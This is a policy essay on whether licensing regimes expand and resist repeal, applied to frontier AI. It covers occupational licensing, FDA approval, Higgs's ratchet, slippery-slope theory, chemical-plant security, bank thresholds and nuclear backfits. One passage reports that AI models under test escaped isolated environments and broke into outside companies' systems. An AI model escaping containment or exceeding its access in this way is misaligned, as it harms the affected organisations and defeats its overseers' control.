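Occupational licensing in the United States is the best-measured case of a licensing regime that grew. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) compiles the licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. It estimates that the share of the workforce in jobs covered by these laws rose from about 5 percent in 1950 to at least 20 percent today. Most of the growth came from new laws.

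A 2008 survey by the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that about 29 percent of workers held a license. The latest official figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, is 21.6 percent, or about 35 million people. The two surveys used different questions, so the lower figure does not mean that licensing has shrunk since 2008.

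*The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) reports Kleiner and Krueger's estimates that licensing raises wages by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Unions raise wages by about the same amount. Higher pay does not prove that workers gained at their customers' expense, since customers will also pay more for better work.

Whether licensing improves the quality of work seems to depend on the occupation. Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, found that licensing midwives in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers. Farronato and colleagues, who studied an online market for home repairs, found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction. These results are consistent with the idea that requiring a license is worthwhile where a bad practitioner can kill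 someone, though two studies cannot establish it.

Carollo and colleagues also provide evidence that supports critics of licensing. They find that states tended to license riskier and more complex jobs first and less risky ones later, and they conclude that many occupations now need a license in most states "despite little apparent risk to consumers". Their measure of risk is a proxy, built from the complexity of a job's tasks, its contact with other people and the worker's autonomy.

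Licensing spread partly because occupations organized politically. In nine major occupations, the probability that a state required a license rose by 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. This supports Stigler's argument better than his own data did. Carollo and colleagues attribute the spread of licensing to both public and private interests, because the danger of a job also helps predict whether and when states licensed it.

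Training requirements for licensed workers did not always grow. Around 1900, barbers needed up to three years of training, but by the 1930s most states had cut this sharply. Friedman's figures on barber colleges start in 1929, so they don't show the earlier reduction. Cosmetologists' requirements started lower than barbers' and had mostly caught up by the 1950s.

Abolishing a license is much rarer. Thornton and Timmons searched forty years of records and found only eight cases in which a state stopped licensing an occupation, two of them because of court rulings. In four of the eight, somebody soon tried to bring the license back. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013. Several of the other occupations had very few members left to defend their licenses. Virginia had four licensed naturopaths when it dropped their license, and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers.

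About 36 states adopted sunset reviews, in which officials periodically consider whether a license should continue. The reviewers rarely recommended ending one, and legislatures usually ignored those recommendations. At least three times, auditors in Hawaii recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers, but the legislature kept the license each time. Bills to abolish many licenses at once also failed. In 2011, Florida's House voted to deregulate 14 occupations, but the Senate rejected the bill. An Indiana legislator withdrew a similar bill after a week.

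Licensed workers lose more from repeal than they gained from the original law. States usually let existing workers keep their jobs without meeting the new requirements, so the supply of workers falls slowly and the benefit of scarcity arrives slowly. After a repeal, newcomers can enter at once and wages can drop immediately. *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering* adds that an established occupation can raise requirements for newcomers more easily because its existing workers are exempt.

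The growth in coverage seen in occupational licensing carries over only partly to a license based on danger. Occupational licenses spread one job at a time, and each job had its own association asking for a law. A frontier license would have a single threshold and a few applicants. Its cost would fall on businesses that buy AI services and on wealthy rivals, who can organize against it in a way that barbers' customers cannot. The market is also national, even global. On Stigler's reasoning, licensing should be hard to obtain under these conditions.

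The evidence on repeal applies better here. A developer that had spent heavily to win approval would, like barbers, lose an advantage if Congress abolished the license, so it would have a reason to defend the license even after the danger had passed.

### Whether approval suits frontier AI

People who lobby over frontier AI licensing are trying to shape a system that might not work. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether the FDA's method, which they call approval regulation, would suit frontier AI. Under this method, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage.

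When companies need approval before they can sell a product, they test more, because regulators usually demand more evidence than companies would gather for themselves. A drug company also earns most from its newest drugs, so it always has another application coming and wants to stay on good terms with the agency. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that rich companies can budget for fines but not for a refusal to let them sell. These incentives would be stronger for AI developers, who release new models every few months. They also give officials influence that isn't written into any statute, because a company with a pending application is unlikely to refuse them a favor.

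Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because of conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas users can modify a model after its release and change what it can do. Drug reviewers know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can count how often they occur in large trials. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI model might cause a catastrophe. Testers can try to provoke dangerous behavior, but they tend to test what they have already imagined. Similarly, regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

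Regulators can also see drug trials, because companies must register a drug before testing it on people. A laboratory can train a model without telling anyone, though the owner of the data center may notice a very large run. Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Within five years, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008.

Each of these gaps is a reason to extend licensing. Officials may want to approve modifications if users can make a safe model dangerous, and to approve deployments if the deploying company changes the model's safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell, like Anderljung and colleagues, worry about theft before release, and they raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or data centers. Someone with no interest in keeping rivals out could favor all of these extensions.

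Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation is more feasible in an industry with few firms, because an agency can watch a few large companies more easily than hundreds of small ones. This makes the two groups in Yandle's coalition hard to separate, since safety campaigners may want an industry small enough to supervise and the leading developers would welcome one too.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic. It calls the approach successful at the FDA and at the agency that approves aircraft, and proposes a version for frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule that out, but they expect governments to learn from lighter rules first, as the United States did with drugs. In 1906 the federal government gained the power to remove harmful drugs from sale, in the 1930s to review them beforehand, and in 1962 to demand proof that they work. To a critic this looks like steady expansion.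 Carpenter and Ezell deny that regulation moves in one direction, and cite deregulation in many fields. Their answer is fair for regulation in general, but occupational licensing has come much closer to moving in one direction than they allow.

### The charge of capture

In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied in a post quoted by Townhall (2026). He said the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He wrote that insisting on their preferred rules first would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

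Sacks is right that no law forces a company to release a model, but each company may fear that the other will not slow down. He advises them to agree not to build superintelligence, yet he refuses to relax antitrust law, which competitors risk breaking if they agree to hold back products. He also says that the fear of lawsuits already makes companies careful. Ball's example of a $5 trillion attack shows the limit of that argument, since no developer could pay for the damage.

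His best point is that the companies want an approval process that "supersedes product liability". A license that protected its holder from lawsuits would give developers a benefit that safety campaigners had no reason to offer. Mandatory rules need not include such protection or even a license, so whether the charge holds depends on the terms of each proposal.

The exemptions for small companies are harder for the capture account to explain, because a company trying to crush start-ups would support a rule whose fixed costs fell on everyone. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, although the bill exempted smaller companies from its heavier duties. Altman's 2023 proposal would also have covered only the most capable systems.

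Stigler argued in 1971 that small firms would do better in politics than in the market, because they have votes and sympathy. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 percent. The large companies accepted this as one of the concessions needed to get the quotas. On that view, an exemption for start-ups may be a concession that a large developer makes to get a rule passed.

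A leading developer may also worry more about other large companies than about start-ups. Suppose a law requires tests that cost $30 million a year. A developer that already spends $28 million on such tests pays only $2 million more, while a large rival that has done none pays the full amount. But a good safety law would have the same effect, since it should cost careful companies little, so we cannot infer the developer's motive from its gain.

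An exemption based on revenue does little to help a large company that publishes its models' weights. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add a filter, but cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. A license that required developers to keep these powers would rule out open release, even for models that did well in tests. In R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026), Mark Dalton argues that restricting models in this way controls who can easily use an ability but not the ability itself. He says that the hacking skills of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model spread to others within weeks. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months suggests a slower spread.

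Open-model developers have commercial interests too. According to Dalton, the Chinese company Zhipu released its open GLM 5.2 model the day after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, at about a fifth of the price of leading American models. Zhipu's founder publicly lamented the sudden restrictions on frontier models. He may have been sincere, but his company was well placed to win the customers Anthropic had just lost.

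That order also fits Stigler's theory poorly, because it hurt one of the leading developers and no American company is known to have sought it. Fear of blame explains it better, since officials had learned of a flaw and would have had to answer for an attack that used it. The obscure standards that the Cato Institute (2026) criticized in July add to the pressure, because an official who approves a model that later causes harm can't defend the decision by citing a clear standard.

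A rule can plainly favor the leading companies without being the result of lobbying. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter showed that an honest agency can end up protecting early entrants, because patients press harder for the first drug to treat their disease than for the fifth. An AI agency might likewise be quicker to approve a developer whose methods it already knew.

A request from the leading developers to lower SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would be a better test of capture. If they had evidence that smaller companies' models had become dangerous, they would be following the reason given in the law's findings, but Stigler's account would fit much better if they asked because start-ups were taking their customers.

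## How crises and precedents widen a rule

Companies and campaigners can press for a broader licensing requirement for years without success, then get it within months of a disaster. The economic historian Robert Higgs thinks that emergencies explain much of the growth of government, because some of the power that officials gain in an emergency outlasts it. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes how a modest decision can make a larger one more likely without any emergency. Either process could extend a licensing requirement beyond the danger that justified it, even if nobody planned it.

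### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), Higgs describes five stages of government growth around a crisis. Government grows at its normal pace, expands suddenly when the crisis begins, stays at its new size while the crisis lasts, shrinks when the crisis ends, and then resumes normal growth. He calls this a ratchet because government doesn't shrink enough to return to its earlier growth path, so it stays larger than it would otherwise have been.

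Suppose an index of government power stands at 100 and normally grows 2 percent a year, so that it would reach 122 after ten years. A war raises it to 180, and after the war it falls to 140 by the tenth year. The war's remaining effect is 18 points, the difference between 140 and 122. Comparing 140 with the original 100 would put the effect at 40 points, because it would wrongly include the 22 points of normal growth.

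Higgs cares less about how much a government spends than about which decisions it controls. A government that hires more soldiers at market wages gets bigger, but one that drafts them also takes away their choice of whether to serve. He thinks governments turn to commands in a crisis because the public wants immediate action and because commands hide costs. Conscription shifts much of the cost of an army from taxpayers, who would see it, to draftees. Licensing has the same attraction. To delay a model for six months, a government could pay the developer to wait, but Congress would have to approve the money, whereas refusing a license adds almost nothing to the budget.

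The usual explanation for why governments keep some emergency powers after a crisis is that agencies and the people they serve defend their programs. Higgs accepts this but thinks it doesn't explain why judges and voters come to tolerate powers they once rejected. He argues that people learn from living under emergency controls. Elections still take place and churches stay open, so the old warnings about state power look exaggerated. Officials get better at running the controls, and some businesses discover that they profit from them.

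Higgs's evidence is mostly historical, and one of his cases involves a license. In 1917 Congress let the president regulate or prohibit dealings in gold, and Woodrow Wilson banned gold exports without a license. In March 1933, long after the First World War, Franklin Roosevelt used the same statute to close the banks, the first of several steps that took the country off the gold standard. The Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic in June 2026 was similar because Congress had granted the power years earlier for other purposes. A yearly count of active licenses would not have shown either power until officials used it.

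By conventional measures, the federal government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute, which has reissued the book. The ratchet could explain that growth, but so could slower causes such as an aging population or the extension of the vote. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complains that economists often treat emergencies as brief departures from a trend set by such causes. Others reject his theory because it doesn't fit every country. Sweden, for example, built a large state despite staying out of both world wars. Readers debating this example on Econlib (2014) replied that the wars had brought crises to Sweden too, and that the trend in the size of its government changed in the 1930s.

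Statistical work gives Higgs partial support. Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori found that the Second World War caused a substantial upward ratchet in American taxes and transfer payments. In *War and the growth of government*, O'Reilly and Powell (2015) examined all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that they permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. This second finding fits Higgs's emphasis on government control better than the popular version of his theory, which is about spending. It is weaker evidence about emergencies much smaller than a war, such as those AI has produced so far.

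Higgs argues that the most important legacies don't appear in statistics. He quotes a historian's remark that wartime service gave a generation of educated Americans "a taste for power". He may be right, but a theory about legacies that statistics can't detect is hard to refute. He says the ratchet has operated fully only since the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century, when American opinion had become favorable to it, and he denies that it is a law of history. Critics who cite him to prove that every emergency license will last therefore claim more than he does.

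### Counting federal restrictions

RegData, a database of American regulations, measures the growth of federal rules by counting five terms that usually create a duty or a ban: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". It counts them in the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules in force. According to the White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026), the total rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to 1.1 million in 2024, an average of 1.9 percent a year.

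The series starts after the world wars and the Depression, so it can't test Higgs's main cases. But the total nearly tripled in a period without a crisis on that scale, which suggests that rules also accumulate for more ordinary reasons.

The growth is not inevitable. The total leveled off during President Trump's first term, rising only slightly between 2016 and 2020, Econlib reports. McLaughlin (2026) finds in *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?* that the total fell by 9,751, or 0.87 percent, in the first year of Trump's second term. At that rate, returning to the 1970 level would take about 72 years.

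The administration counted 646 deregulatory actions and five significant new regulations in 2025. But 428 of the 646 were guidance documents, policy letters and internal materials, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion*, which concludes that agencies mainly slowed their output of new rules. The slowdown may not last, since agencies issued 3,248 final rules in 2024 and 2,441 in 2025, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations* (2026) projected 3,000 for 2026. Virginia made a deeper cut by listing its restrictions and tracking its progress against a target. It removed about 33 percent of them in four years, according to Third Order's *The Freedom Frequency*, a newsletter by RegData's founder.

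The count is a poor measure of the burden of regulation. In The Regulatory Review's *Cutting Through the Rhetoric of Cutting Red Tape* (2018), the law professor Jodi Short points out that a mine operator's duty to put the right telephone number on a form counts as much as a duty to maintain elaborate safety procedures. The count doesn't reflect whether a rule covers a handful of people or millions of workplaces, or whether it is enforced. It also includes duties that bind officials, so a regulation saying that an agency "must" decide on a license within thirty days would add one to the total, even though it protects applicants. RegData's method has also changed. Until version 4.0, it missed restrictions in lists and bullet points, according to QuantGov's *RegData 4.1 User Guide*.

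The Regulatory Review's *Improving How We Measure Cumulative Regulatory Impact* defends counting partly because counts exposed how little the first Trump administration had cut, despite its claims. But counts are nearly useless for judging whether a license has expanded. An agency could lower a compute threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and so cover many more models, without adding any of the five terms. The letters that imposed a license requirement on Anthropic never entered the Code, so a count would miss them.

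### How one decision makes the next more likely

In "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope" (2003), Volokh describes several ways in which a decision that someone might accept can raise the chance of a later one that the same person opposes. These mechanisms can work separately or together.

One decision can lower the cost of the next. A city that has put up cameras to deter street crime can add face recognition for little more than the price of the software. Suppose that licensing smaller AI models would bring benefits worth $150 million, but would require a new agency costing $100 million and reviews costing $80 million. Nobody would create the agency for that purpose. If it already exists to license the largest models, the extension costs only $80 million and becomes worthwhile. There is a good economic reason for this kind of expansion, though people who object to licensing on grounds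 of liberty will dislike it just as much.

A law can also change attitudes. Few voters have time to study AI, so many may take a licensing requirement as a sign that models are dangerous and that officials can judge them. Higgs describes similar learning during emergencies, but the process Volokh describes can happen without one.

People who argue for equal treatment start by pointing to those the rule exempts. A developer that needs a license for a model trained with 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can object that a rival's better model, trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, needs none. The legislature could treat the two alike by licensing both or by exempting both. The argument favors expansion only if lawmakers have come to see the license as normal and the exemption as an anomaly.

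Political momentum works through beliefs about who is winning. If a licensing bill passes easily, legislators may decide that AI companies are weaker than they looked, and donors and undecided groups may join the winning side. Opponents therefore have some reason to fight even a harmless bill. Supporters take a risk when they force an early vote, because a defeat can create momentum against licensing.

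### Three options and two votes

Volokh's mechanism of multi-peaked preferences needs no change in anyone's opinions. It depends on voters who like both extremes better than the middle. Suppose a legislature can have no licensing, narrow licensing or broad licensing, and that its voters rank the options like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
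| 35% | Narrow | None | Broad |
| 30% | None | Broad | Narrow |
| 35% | Broad | Narrow | None |

The 30 percent have the unusual preferences. They might think that a license for a few companies lets officials pick favorites, and that if licensing has to exist, it should at least treat everyone alike.

The legislature first chooses narrow licensing over no licensing by 70 to 30. Later someone proposes to broaden it. The 30 percent who wanted no licensing can no longer have their first choice, so they side with the supporters of broad licensing, which wins by 65 to 35. Yet if the legislature had voted directly between no licensing and broad licensing, no licensing would have won by 65 to 35.

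This result assumes that voters do not look ahead. If the supporters of narrow licensing foresaw that passing it would lead to broad licensing, which they like least, they would vote against it. Narrow licensing would then lose by 65 to 35, even though 70 percent of voters prefer it to no licensing. Volokh counts this as a harm of slippery slopes, because people block moderate measures that might not stay moderate. A believable limit on later expansion would therefore help supporters of narrow licensing as well as opponents of broad licensing.

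The slope also depends on who controls the agenda. If anyone could call a third vote, between broad licensing and none, the legislature would repeal the license by 65 to 35. The rarity of repeal in occupational licensing suggests that legislatures often never hold such a vote. For broad licensing to win a majority over narrow, more than half of the 30 percent must prefer it, and nobody has shown that so many voters or legislators think this way about AI. The example proves that a majority can end up with a license it would have rejected at the start, but not that this is likely.

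### Vague words and bad arguments

"The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent" (2003), by the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, describes how the categories a rule uses can create slippery slopes. Suppose a law requires a license for "dangerous" models, and officials score each model from 0 to 100. Everyone agrees that a model scoring 80 is dangerous. Officials see no meaningful difference between 80 and 79, so they require a license at 79 too, then use that decision as a precedent for 78. After thirty such decisions, they require licenses for models that score 50, which nobody would have called dangerous at the start.

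The same reasoning also works in reverse. Officials could start by exempting a harmless model that scores 20, then exempt models that score 21 and 22, and eventually exempt models that everyone had considered dangerous. Vagueness makes a category easy to stretch, but something else, such as officials' fear of blame, has to determine whether the rule widens or narrows.

Principled limits do not necessarily hold better than drafted ones. The test of added risk is principled, but officials can stretch its key word, "significantly", one case at a time. They can't stretch a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP this way, but the number has little to do with danger, so its defenders have no good answer to the argument that equally dangerous models should be treated alike.

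Rizzo and Whitman also write that a slippery-slope argument needs a first decision that seems acceptable, a later one that is clearly bad, and a process by which the first makes the second more likely. Without that process, the argument is a fallacy, because it shows only that one law could follow another. It is also a fallacy to infer that the two ends of a scale are the same because there is no sharp boundary between them. For example, a model scoring 20 is not dangerous just because nobody can say exactly where danger begins.

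A more common mistake is to treat a possible slide from narrow to broad licensing as certain. If broad licensing is four steps away, and each step has a 70 percent chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching it is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24 percent. The critic should then compare this with the chance of broad licensing if the legislature does nothing. If there is a 20 percent chance that a future disaster would lead to broad licensing anyway, the narrow license adds only about four percentage points. Dean Ball's argument for acting early implies that a narrow license could even lower the chance of broad licensing.

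### Drug law in 1938 and 1962

Congress twice widened American drug law after a disaster. Under the 1906 act, a company could sell a new medicine without testing its safety. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal officials could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

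Supporters had been trying to get a bill replacing the 1906 act through Congress since 1933. The deaths helped it pass in 1938, and legislators added a requirement that companies give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The agency could refuse, but if it did nothing for sixty days, or up to 180 if it extended the period, the company could go ahead. The law therefore created a notice period with a veto rather than a full license. The requirement closely matched the problem the disaster had exposed, because a simple animal test would have revealed the poison.

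The 1962 act followed thalidomide, which injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey had kept the drug off the American market under the existing law, but its American distributor had sent samples to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to patients in loosely supervised trials. Congress tightened the rules for trials and required researchers to seek patients' consent, with some exceptions. It also required companies to prove that a drug works, and it ended automatic approval when the regulator did not object in time, which turned a notice requirement into a license.

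The rules on trials closed the gap that thalidomide had exposed. The requirement to prove effectiveness had much less to do with that gap, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun investigating the drug industry's high prices in 1959, and his bill was in trouble when the news about thalidomide broke. The disaster therefore won votes for a provision that its supporters had wanted for other reasons.

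A defender of the 1962 act can fairly reply that its effectiveness requirement served the original concern with safety, because nobody can judge whether a drug's side effects are acceptable without knowing whether the drug works. That argument also shows how far a concern with safety can extend a rule. The requirement also applied to drugs that had entered the market since 1938, and reviewers eventually judged about 1,000 of more than 3,000 products ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the act had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little sign that the remaining ones were better. His critics answered that the decline had begun before 1962.

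In both episodes the law widened in steps, and Congress did not narrow it once the alarm had passed. Neither therefore fits Higgs's ratchet, in which a partial retreat follows the crisis. The disaster largely determined when the law widened, while bills already before Congress shaped much of what was added. But both are famous cases in which a disaster did lead to a law, so they don't show how often disasters lead to no new law.

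### The intrusions of July 2026 and the midterm elections

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had reached four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organizations, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company.

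On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which his office said these incidents made necessary (MeriTalk, 2026). The bill would pause all advanced AI development until a new agency had rules in place. That goes well beyond the failures that prompted it, which mostly occurred during tests. Supporters can answer that companies unable to contain their current models should not build stronger ones.

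The intrusions did not push everyone toward licensing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Congress to concentrate on cybersecurity because of the intrusions, and lists bills that would let victims sue the developers of AI agents or set security standards for organizations that use them. At least one proposal now before Congress also predates the intrusions. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend models in an emergency, in June. As with drugs in 1937, the intrusions gave supporters of an existing bill a new argument.

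The November midterm elections made legislation more likely by giving Democrats majorities in Congress. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Abdul El-Sayed, whose framework builds on the Sanders and Casar bill.

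The results are weak evidence that voters want a license for frontier models. The poll combined AI with data centers, and people may oppose a data center because of its effect on their electricity bills. Legislators may still treat the vote as a mandate for frontier rules, which is the mechanism Volokh calls political momentum. But the president belongs to the other party, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and the energy costs of data centers. Large bipartisan majorities are therefore possible on a related subject, though a license for models would divide the parties far more.

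AI rules can be withdrawn, as two were in 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January, and his Commerce Department abandoned the diffusion rule in May. Both withdrawals were possible without a vote in Congress. Neither rule had followed a disaster, and the diffusion rule's main requirements had not yet taken effect, so the public had no experience of it and few businesses had reason to defend it. Higgs's theory gives no reason to expect such rules to last.

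The June 2026 order against Anthropic is closer to a full cycle. The government imposed a license requirement in an apparent emergency and withdrew it after 18 days, but left the company's promises about future models in place. It is hard to generalize from one short episode involving one company. The July intrusions could provide a better test, but only if Congress passes a law in response and later has a calm period to reconsider it. It had passed no such law by early December 2026.

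## What has stopped or shrunk licensing regimes

Congress has sometimes given up powers it created after a crisis. In 2018 it freed many banks from rules it had imposed after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2023 it let an anti-terrorism program for chemical plants expire. In other cases, a cost test, a set of exemptions, a court ruling or a fixed limit in a statute has restrained a regime. Some of these regimes are not strictly licensing regimes, but a legislature could write any of these restraints into a license for frontier AI.

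### An expiry date for chemical security

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began regulating sites where terrorists might steal or release dangerous chemicals. According to *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (Gottron 2020), a site that held more than a set amount of any of 322 chemicals had to complete an online survey. Officials used the survey to decide whether the site was high-risk and, if so, to place it in one of four tiers. By December 2019 about 42,000 sites had completed the survey, and officials had classified 3,310 of them as high-risk.

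Only the high-risk sites had to write a security plan, get the department's approval for it and admit inspectors every two years. The plan had to meet 18 performance standards, but officials could not require any particular measure. A plant could operate while officials reviewed its plan, so the program was slightly weaker than a license.

Sites could leave the program by becoming less dangerous, and hundreds left or moved to a lower tier, for example by switching chemicals or keeping smaller stocks. A member of Congress who had helped found the program said the number of high-risk sites had halved since it began (Congressional Record, 2019). That figure comes from a supporter, and some of the chemicals may only have moved to other sites. But a regime has a principled limit if it releases those it regulates once they stop posing the danger, and that limit seems to have worked here.

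The statute also limited the program in a way that conflicted with its purpose, by exempting water and sewage works. In 2019 the department estimated that the exemption left out more than 9,700 high-risk sites. Covering them would have nearly quadrupled the program. Water utilities objected that a shutdown order could leave a town without drinking water or fire protection, and Congress kept the exemption.

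The program ended because its authority expired. Congress had given the original 2006 authority a termination date and kept extending it. The last extension ran to July 27, 2023, according to *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes*, a list compiled by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the program. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that the House voted 409 to 1 that July to extend the program for two more years.

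On July 26 Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Paul argued that owners and insurers already had good reason to protect chemical plants, that the program duplicated others, and that big companies like regulations because small rivals can't afford them. He offered to let the program continue if the Senate also passed his bill to check every new proposal for duplication. Peters refused to tie the two together, and the Senate soon left for its recess.

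Paul had some evidence for each of his last two points. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, found that at least 550 of the 3,300 covered sites were also subject to other federal programs, though that is only a sixth of them. Dow, BASF and the main chemical trade association all wanted the program renewed. They may have valued the security, but they also had a commercial reason. Gottron notes that if the program ended, plants that had already paid for fences and alarms could be at a disadvantage against newcomers that didn't have to.

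Most reviews of occupational licenses had failed to end them, but the expiry date ended this program because its supporters needed a new law to keep it. One senator could therefore end the program by delaying that law, even though 409 members of the House supported renewal. The date was unrelated to the danger, since the chemicals were as dangerous on July 28 as they had been the day before.

According to *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023), the lapse ended about 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which had been finding security gaps. The lapse also ended checks of about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist and halted a plan to raise the program's physical and cybersecurity standards. Murray, who led the agency's chemical security work, thought the checks would probably have caught someone in the first four months. But the program had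 found 13 people on the watchlist in about eight years, or roughly one every seven months, which puts the chance at a little under half. People on the watchlist are also not necessarily planning an attack.

GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, three years after the lapse, reports that the agency never assessed the effects and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a usable form. Its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in one year. The auditors recommended a voluntary way to check employees, a service that had cost about $500,000 a year, but the department rejected it. Agency officials and the companies the auditors interviewed consider the missing checks a serious risk. They may be right, but nobody planned to measure the effects of ending the regime, so the lapse provides little evidence about whether the regime was necessary.

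### A higher threshold for banks

A bank needs a charter to operate, and the largest banks must also meet stricter standards. After the 2008 crisis, Congress applied these standards to every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets. They included tests of whether a bank could survive a recession and rules on how much cash or easily sold assets it must hold.

In 2018, after smaller regional banks complained that Congress had treated them like Wall Street giants, it raised the threshold at which stricter standards applied automatically to $250 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) explains that the law removed most of these standards for banks below $100 billion. For banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, it gave the Federal Reserve discretion to apply them if doing so would promote financial stability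 or the bank's own soundness.

The Federal Reserve also raised its own threshold for closer supervision, from $50 billion to $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10, when it had about $212 billion in assets.

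The Federal Reserve (2023) called the collapse "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank", but also criticized its own supervisors and the loosening of the rules. The higher supervisory threshold had delayed closer supervision by at least three years. Even after the bank passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, its first official stress test was not due until 2024 because of long transition periods. The Federal Reserve calculated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 percent short by February 2023. It would also have reported $1.9 billion less capital, because those rules would have required it to count losses on securities it had not yet sold.

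These figures show that the old rules would probably have forced the bank to act, but they don't prove that it would have survived. The review says it is hard to divide the blame for a single failure, and that the bank might have limited its growth to avoid the stricter rules. Supervisors had also found problems without getting them fixed, leaving 31 criticisms unresolved when the bank failed. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* disputes the emphasis on the 2018 reform and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's tightening of financial conditions.

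The banking panic mostly did not bring the lost powers back, although Higgs's theory predicts that it would. Regulators proposed stiffer capital requirements but never finalized them, and in March 2026 they proposed easing the requirements, as Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* reports. One part of the new plan does respond to the collapse. It would make certain large banks count unrealized gains and losses in their capital, according to the OCC (2026), one of the regulators. But the thresholds of $100 billion and $250 billion were still in force that month.

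Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has suggested raising bank thresholds further by linking them to the size of the economy. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* estimates that the $250 billion threshold would rise to about $355 billion. The *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) argues that without such a link, economic growth alone pushes banks into stricter categories.

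The dollar figures are drafted limits, but indexing them is principled because the damage from a bank's failure depends partly on the bank's size relative to the economy. A bank with $250 billion in assets therefore matters less as the economy grows. This reasoning does not apply to training compute, because a model that can help make a pathogen does not become safer when other models get larger.

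### A cost test for nuclear reactors

A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. In the 1970s, regulators ordered changes to plants they had already licensed, including some that were running and others that were half built. They ordered many more after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, reported in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that between the early and late 1970s, the steel needed for a plant of a given output grew by 41 percent and the length of piping by 50 percent.

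A backfit is an order to change an approved plant. A 1970 rule already limited backfits to those that added substantial protection, but officials seldom applied it. Under industry pressure, the commission adopted a stricter rule in 1985 that required staff to show that a change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justified the cost.

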